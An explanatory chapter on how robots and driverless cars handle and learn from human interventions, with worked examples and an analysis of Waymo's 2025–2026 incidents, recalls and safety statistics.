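The plan may also be out of date. Suppose it specifies the car's position at each moment, assuming a speed of 15 metres per second, but the person slows to 5 metres per second for four seconds. The car is now 40 metres behind the plan, and a tracking controller would accelerate to catch up, perhaps towards the hazard that made the person slow down. When the person hands back control, the planner has to discard the old trajectory and start a new one from the car's measured position and speed.

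Making a new plan after a person intervenes does not help if the planner cannot handle the situation the person leaves it in. The person may have steered halfway into the next lane to get around a lorry, for example. A takeover can immediately put an imitation-trained planner in a position so unlike its training data that state drift would take many steps to reach it. A planner that uses its recent motion as an input can also be misled, because a person produced that motion. If somebody has been holding a walking robot back, a module that infers the robot's load from its joint movements may greatly overestimate it.

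Engineers can therefore design the software to take back control only when the car's speed, heading and position are within the range it can handle. Otherwise the person keeps driving. Some designs transfer control gradually by averaging the two commands, giving the software's more and more weight. This works when both commands follow a similar path, but if the person is steering left around an obstacle and the planner would steer right, the average leads straight into it.

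### Treating a push as a correction

An arm under impedance control returns to its original path after every push. If a person pushes the arm down because it is carrying a cup too high above the table, it rises again as soon as they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats such a push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong.

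Their robot gives each path a cost θ·Φ. The list Φ contains measurable features of the path, such as its height above the table, and θ contains the weight of each feature. When a person pushes, the robot does the following:

1. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The original path is ξ_R and the bent path is ξ_H.
2. It assumes that the person prefers ξ_H, so the right weights should give ξ_H a lower cost than ξ_R.
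3. It looks for weights that achieve this without moving far from its present estimate θ̂. It minimises θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] + |θ − θ̂|²/(2α), where α sets how much it learns from one push.
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update θ̂_new = θ̂ − α·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].
5. It plans a new path with the new weights.

For example, suppose the cost is the length of the path plus θ times its average height, both in metres. The robot starts with θ = 0, so it ignores height and carries the cup at an average of 40 centimetres. The person's push lowers that average to 20 centimetres. With α = 5, the new weight is 0 − 5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 1. The robot will now accept a path up to 10 centimetres longer if that lowers the cup's average height by 10 centimetres, and it will apply the new weight to the rest of the movement without another push.

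Bajcsy and colleagues compared the method with impedance control on a real robot arm. The ten participants spent less effort and time correcting the arm when it learned.

People do not push that precisely, though. If the push that lowers the cup also moves it 5 centimetres closer to a laptop, the same formula reduces the weight the robot gives to keeping away from the laptop. A follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), lets each push change only one weight.

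Some pushes are accidents, and others concern something missing from the robot's list of features. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot estimate how well any choice of feature weights could explain a push. If none explains it well, the robot changes its weights very little. This limits the damage from a misunderstanding, but the robot still does not learn what the person wanted.

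### Learning from takeovers

Bajcsy's method needs a list of features, which nobody has for most driving or household tasks. Researchers can instead use takeovers as training examples. In DAgger, a person provides steering examples while the planner stays in control, but people steer poorly when their steering has no effect. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) let the person watch, take over when the car gets into trouble, and drive until it is safe again. Only this part of the drive becomes new training data. The method did better than plain imitation and DAgger in simulated driving and on a real car. The researchers also recorded how much the outputs of an ensemble of networks differed at each takeover, and used this to set a threshold for when to trust the planner.

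Relying on someone to watch all the time is impractical for a fleet. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot ask for help when the situation is unfamiliar or when its learned estimate of the chance of success is low. The operator states how often they are willing to help, and the software sets its thresholds accordingly. In a study with ten people, each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Robot performance was 80 per cent higher than with the next best method, and the people's own performance was 58 per cent higher.

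A robot that only copies corrections will rarely do better than the person who gives them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method in which the robot learns both from corrections and from the success or failure of its own attempts. The person steps in often at first and less as the robot improves. The tasks included assembling electronics and coordinating two arms, and after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on each, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, their success rate was about twice that of the comparison methods, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

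The robotics company Physical Intelligence extended this approach to a large vision-language-action policy, π∗0.6, in November 2025. The company first trains a network to predict how many more steps the robot will need to finish. This makes it possible to grade a stretch of behaviour by comparing predictions:

advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken

If the prediction falls from 200 to 100 over 50 steps, the advantage is +50, so the robot has done better than expected. If the prediction rises from 200 to 220 over the same number of steps, the advantage is −70. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with each action labelled "good" only if its advantage was high enough. The company labels every human correction as good. In operation, the policy always receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

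Physical Intelligence reports that, in its own tests, the robots made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry, and that on some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved failures. The method combines practice with corrections, so the tests do not show how much the corrections contributed.

### Errors that nobody corrects

All methods that rely on takeovers share a bias, because people intervene only where they notice trouble. Suppose that in one month a planner makes 80 conspicuous errors and 20 inconspicuous ones, such as passing cyclists slightly too closely. A supervisor who notices 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second will intervene 74 times. If training on these takeovers removes all the conspicuous errors and none of the others, the supervisor will intervene only twice the next month. Interventions will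 have fallen by 97 per cent but errors by only 80 per cent, and the supervisor will miss 18 of the 20 errors that remain.

People also react late. If a supervisor takes a second to respond and the planner makes ten decisions a second, the recording contains about ten bad decisions before the takeover. HG-DAgger trains the planner to recover from the resulting situation but not to avoid it. The grading in π∗0.6 can mark those earlier decisions as poor if its prediction network detects that they made matters worse.

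ThriftyDAgger catches some errors that a person would overlook, but it misses those that its networks rate as both familiar and successful. People can also inspect a random sample of recordings in which nobody intervened. If they find no errors in 300 independent recordings, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all such recordings contain an error they would recognise.

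### Remote help and the San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis have no supervisor on board. When a Waymo car cannot confidently choose how to proceed, it contacts a remote team. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the remote worker advises the car on the safest action without taking control, and the car usually then carries on.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Michele Riva, a passenger, said his car kept moving through quieter streets but stopped without explanation at a very busy junction a minute from his destination. A second Fortune report (2025) described another resident who found five Waymo cars crowding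 the junction outside his home. The driver who picked him up had to swerve between them.

Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. It suspended service that evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon, after tow trucks had spent hours removing cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that cars had blocked some emergency vehicles and that he had called Waymo's chief executive to have them taken off the road.

Experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo gave a different explanation three days after the blackout, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. A surge of these requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had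 worked in smaller blackouts.

The average number of staff busy at once is the rate of requests multiplied by the average time each one takes. In an invented example, a fleet of 1,000 cars makes 10 requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds, so five people are busy on average. If the requests are independent, a team of 12 can answer more than 99 per cent of them without delay, because many cars are very unlikely to need help in the same half-minute.

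Now a blackout gives all the cars the same problem, and requests rise to 200 a minute. Answering them would take 100 people, but the 12 on duty can handle only 24 a minute, so a queue forms. It stops growing only because waiting cars make no new requests. A rate of 200 requests a minute from 1,000 cars means that each car drives for five minutes between requests. With 24 answers a minute, only 24 × 5 = 120 cars can be driving at any time. The other 880 are stopped in the street, and each waits about 37 minutes for an answer.

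The real delays may have been longer or shorter, since Waymo's account does not give the number of staff or requests. But remote staff are as vulnerable as the breakdown crews in the previous section to a fault that affects many vehicles at once. Hiring for the worst case would mean paying nearly 90 more people who would normally have nothing to do.

Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. If this removed 19 out of 20 requests in the example, the rate would fall back to 10 a minute and the original team could cope, but people would also lose 19 out of 20 opportunities to catch a mistake.

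The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. He also speculated that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

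Smith also objects to what a car does while it waits. Waymo classes its system as level 4, which means it must be able to reach a safe stop without a person's help. Smith argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. A longer wait would have done less harm if each car had first pulled over, and the same is true of the Wuhan stoppage three months later.

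Someone on the spot can sometimes move a stranded car. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, and a police officer took manual control and parked the car in a garage, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. The article also reports that new Californian rules require operators to respond to emergency services within 30 seconds. An operator that normally meets this limit could miss it during a blackout unless it keeps calls from emergency services out of the general queue.

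### When the remote answer is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of a road in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators at the NTSB. It then prompted remote staff to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

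The car was behaving correctly until it received help. Asking a person for confirmation improves safety only if the person is right more often than the car in the cases where the car asks. If the car would be right in 97 per cent of these cases and the person in 95 per cent, following every answer raises the error rate from 3 to 5 per cent and adds delay. An operator could let the car act on a single answer that makes it more cautious, but require a second person to agree before it passes something that looks like a school bus with its signals on. The second opinion takes staff time, so the operator would have to reserve it for the few questions where a wrong "No" could kill someone.

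This incident is also a reason to avoid labelling every human correction as good, as the training of π∗0.6 does. A planner that learned from the Michigan worker's answer would become more likely to pass a school bus.

### The officer who disappeared from view

During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. An officer's signal is a direct instruction to the planner and overrides the usual rules, but the car has to recognise and remember it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that autonomous vehicles in Austin had previously ignored police officers.

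On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the stop line of a junction where officers were directing traffic, after one of them signalled it to stop, as TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts from the company's recall filing. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

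A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, probably describes the same collision. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) gives the place as Austin and the month as May, with the day redacted. According to the report, the Waymo car waited for cross traffic to clear and then entered the junction while an officer was waving through a car from the side. The Waymo car slowed to yield, and the front corners of the two cars collided. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h). Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed. The report also lists the Waymo car as inside its operational design domain, the conditions its system is designed to handle.

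What the planner failed to retain was the order to stop. AutoSpies' interpretation is that the car forgot the order once the officer was out of sight. The software might instead have remembered it but taken the clear junction as a sign that it no longer applied. Either way, the order should have stayed in force until someone lifted it:

- If the car sees a signal to stop, the order becomes "stop".
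- If it sees a signal to go, the order becomes "go".
- If it sees neither, the order stays as it was.

A planner that considers only what is currently visible treats a hidden traffic officer as absent. Tracking software already avoids this mistake with vehicles by assuming that a car that disappears behind a lorry is still there.

The car cannot treat the order as permanent, because officers sometimes leave without signalling to every car. Suppose officers hold a lane for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If a lorry hides the officer for two seconds, the probability that the order still applies is e^(−2/30), or 94 per cent. After a minute without a view of the officer, it is only 14 per cent. Waiting two seconds for the lorry to pass barely delays the car, but after a minute the car needs another way to find out whether the order still applies. It could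 creep forward for a better view or ask for remote help, although a remote worker who relies on the car's cameras cannot see past the lorry either.

Waymo's cars had shown a similar fault at school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars stopped or stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The signal to stop was still active when the car moved, so better memory alone would not have been enough, and the car also had to give the signal priority over its reasons to move. The filing mentions one such reason, a set of features meant to keep Waymo cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles.

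In mid-September 2026, Waymo began sending its cars a hand-signal software update meant to make them respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency staff. It completed the update on 6 November, almost six months after the collision, and filed recall 26E087 on 19 November, together with another about closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies reports that the filing was late partly because Waymo and the regulator had been discussing how robotaxis should handle traffic that people direct by hand.

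## What driverless fleets have met on public roads

In November 2026, Waymo filed its hand-signal recall at the same time as its second recall that year for driving into closed freeway lanes. Its cars had also driven into flood water and past stopped school buses. Engineers repairing such a fault need to know whether the car failed to perceive the hazard, misjudged it or chose the wrong response. The main evidence is recall filings, which the manufacturer writes and NHTSA publishes, so it is largely the company's own account.

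Some of Waymo's earlier crashes happened because its software missed thin objects such as chains and gates. NBC Washington reports at least seven such low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Better detection would probably have prevented these, but in most of the later cases the car had already detected something.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. The incident led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles.

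The car detected the water, so the fault lay in a later step. Its software may have classified the water as shallow enough to drive through, or given too little weight to the chance that it was deep. Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing.

The choice depends on the harm each action could do as well as on the likely depth. Suppose stopping on such a road does 1 unit of harm on average, because another vehicle may hit the car, and driving into deep water does 200. Stopping is then better whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1 in 200, so the car should stop even if the water is 99 per cent likely to be shallow. Slowing down helps with many hazards because it gives the sensors more time, but cameras and lidar cannot detect the road through muddy water at any speed.

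Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall concerned only faster roads, so the flooded streets may have been slower ones that the new limits did not cover.

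### Closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights.

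In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo says, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave more priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If a car recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard, better cone detection will not help. The simulated planners that often stayed in a mapped lane closed by cones had a different weakness, since they had no competing hazard to avoid.

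Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers reports that eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It briefly drove on the shoulder until police blocked it. The car had evidently detected the police vehicles, but it may have treated them as ordinary slow traffic.

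On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips nationwide and issued recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, and it reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, according to The Straits Times.

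The June software did not solve the problem, and it is unclear from these counts whether it helped. Finding out would require comparing the number of incidents per closed lane the cars encountered before and after the update.

### School buses

According to NHTSA's recall filing, the fault behind the school-bus recall came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After the release, a car waiting for a bus could recognise the bus but wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and so move off.

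NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped beside a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo updated its software between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault but no collisions.

Violations continued after the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded another on 1 December. Besides the January incident in which a remote worker wrongly answered "No", the NTSB lists another incident, two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further incident on 25 March 2026.

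In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

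The rate of incidents may have fallen after the update even though most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, 60 per cent would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters. Those 15 illegal passings would still show that the update had not solved the problem.

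The January incident also shows that the same violation can have different causes. The update stopped cars from setting off to get out of the bus's way, but it could not correct a remote worker's wrong answer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

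### Cases at other operators

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. This dragged her about 6 metres and made her injuries worse.

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a supervising driver, after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare and fog. One crash killed a pedestrian, and the investigation was still under way in May 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). Tesla's software relies on cameras, so glare can affect all its views of the road ahead at once. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which sun glare affects much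 less.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. An open investigation does not establish a defect. The companies also cannot be ranked by their number of investigations, because their fleets differ in size, where they drive and whether a person supervises.

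### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo first responded to both the flood and the closed lanes by narrowing its cars' operational design domain. A company can do this quickly, and it does not need to know the cause of the fault, since a car kept off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

Avoiding a hazard works best when the company knows in advance where it will be. Freeways are on the map, so Waymo can exclude them completely. It can also exclude planned roadworks if it has accurate information about them. Floods and emergency closures happen at short notice, so a company can avoid only the places and times where they are likely.

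Suppose weather limits keep the cars away from 90 per cent of the flooded roads they would otherwise meet, but the cars still drive into the water in half of the remaining cases. The limits prevent nine tenths of the incidents, although the cars are no better at handling a flooded road. If the fleet then triples, incidents rise to 30 per cent of the original number.

School buses run at known hours, so a driverless fleet could avoid most of them by not driving at those times, though this would remove the service at a busy time of day. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were usually travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

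Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere, because a trip that avoids the freeway may be longer and pass more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. The driverless fleet stops gaining experience of the excluded roads, though Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with a person behind the wheel. California will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

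### Why the overall crash rate can still be low

By Waymo's own figures, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In June 2026, Engadget cited 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians. Rivers cites a September claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. In the company's 2025 comparison, the reduction was smaller for less serious crashes, at 78 per cent for all crashes with injuries and 62 per cent for crashes reported to the police.

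Waymo compares its crashes per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. Many minor collisions involving human drivers go unreported, so the estimate has to allow for them. Serious crashes are harder to miss, but there are fewer of them, which makes the comparison less precise. For example, if human drivers would have had 25 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2, the reduction would be 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 71 to 99 per cent.

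The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. An average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The human figures also include trips in weather that Waymo's cars avoid, unless researchers adjust for this.

The insurer Swiss Re also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but it did the study with Waymo. A more independent analysis of federal data by the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew. But a falling rate does not by itself show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

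Even if these figures are correct, a fleet can have few crashes and still fail repeatedly in one situation. In an invented example, human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has 2. The fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes 1 per cent of those it meets, which makes 100 violations over the same distance. If one violation in 1,000 leads to a serious crash, the fault adds an average of only 0.1 serious crashes to the fleet's total.

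The fleet's crash rate would still be about 90 per cent below that of human drivers. If human drivers passed 0.1 per cent of stopped buses, however, the fleet would pass them ten times as often. Children getting off a bus would face that higher risk even if the fleet made roads safer on average. Violations that cause no collision, such as those behind Waymo's school-bus recall, do not appear in crash statistics.

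### What mileage can show

Suppose a certain type of event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, independently of earlier events. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without such an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is therefore

λ ≤ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the bound would be 4.7/n and the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

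Large fleets have made 275 million miles a more attainable distance. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that rate they would cover it in less than three years. By spring 2026, the company was citing data from 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The bound holds only for conditions like those the fleet has driven in. If one mile in 10,000 was in a freeway construction zone, 170 million miles would include only 17,000 such miles. Even if no incidents occurred in them, the upper bound on the rate there would be about one incident every 5,700 miles. For school buses, encounters are a better measure than miles. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which would make it possible to calculate a failure rate per encounter.

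A bound calculated from past mileage also holds only if the software stays the same. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release that caused the school-bus fault. Even with no violations over that distance, the upper bound would have been 3 violations per 100 million miles. In about two months with the new release, Waymo's cars received 12 citations related to the fault. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one every 1.4 million miles, a rate more than 20 times the bound.

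NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before the one in Atlanta. Waymo says the fault first appeared with the August release. Both claims can be true if cars passed buses for other reasons before then, but mileage driven with older software is weak evidence about a fault introduced later.

Incidents in a fleet are also not independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day, probably because they ran the same software and met similar closures. Treating them as seven independent events would make the estimated rate look more precise than it is.

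### Many kinds of rare surprise

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December 2025 recall did not fully solve the school-bus problem. He argues more generally in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing surprises one at a time may bring little improvement if there are very many kinds and each is very rare.

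Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles on average, or about 1,000 times in 100 million miles, and engineers permanently fix every kind they see.

The number of surprises a fleet meets does not, on its own, show how much risk remains. The same number could come from 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, or from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. In the first case, the fleet will almost certainly meet every kind, and engineers can remove nearly all the risk. In the second, it will meet only about 950 kinds, and correcting them all will reduce the rate of surprises by less than 10 per cent.

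How often surprises repeat is more informative. The Good–Turing method estimates the share of surprises that come from unseen kinds by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. In the second case, about 905 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so kinds nobody has seen yet would account for roughly 90 per cent of the original rate. In the first case, the estimate would be close to zero.

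The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when no component is broken but the design or its performance is inadequate for the situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with varied tests and road driving, set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, and keep monitoring vehicles after launch.

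Closed lanes and stopped school buses are common on American roads, and after the first incidents Waymo knew that its cars could mishandle them. Koopman's argument can explain why new kinds of failure keep appearing, but not, by itself, why a known failure recurs after a fix.

Part of the answer may be that one familiar situation can contain many different causes of failure. At a stopped school bus, a wrong prediction caused some violations and a wrong answer from remote assistance caused another. A developer who groups failures by situation would count these as one repeated problem rather than two different ones. The Good–Turing estimate depends on how failures are grouped, so broad categories can make the remaining unknown risk look much smaller than it is.
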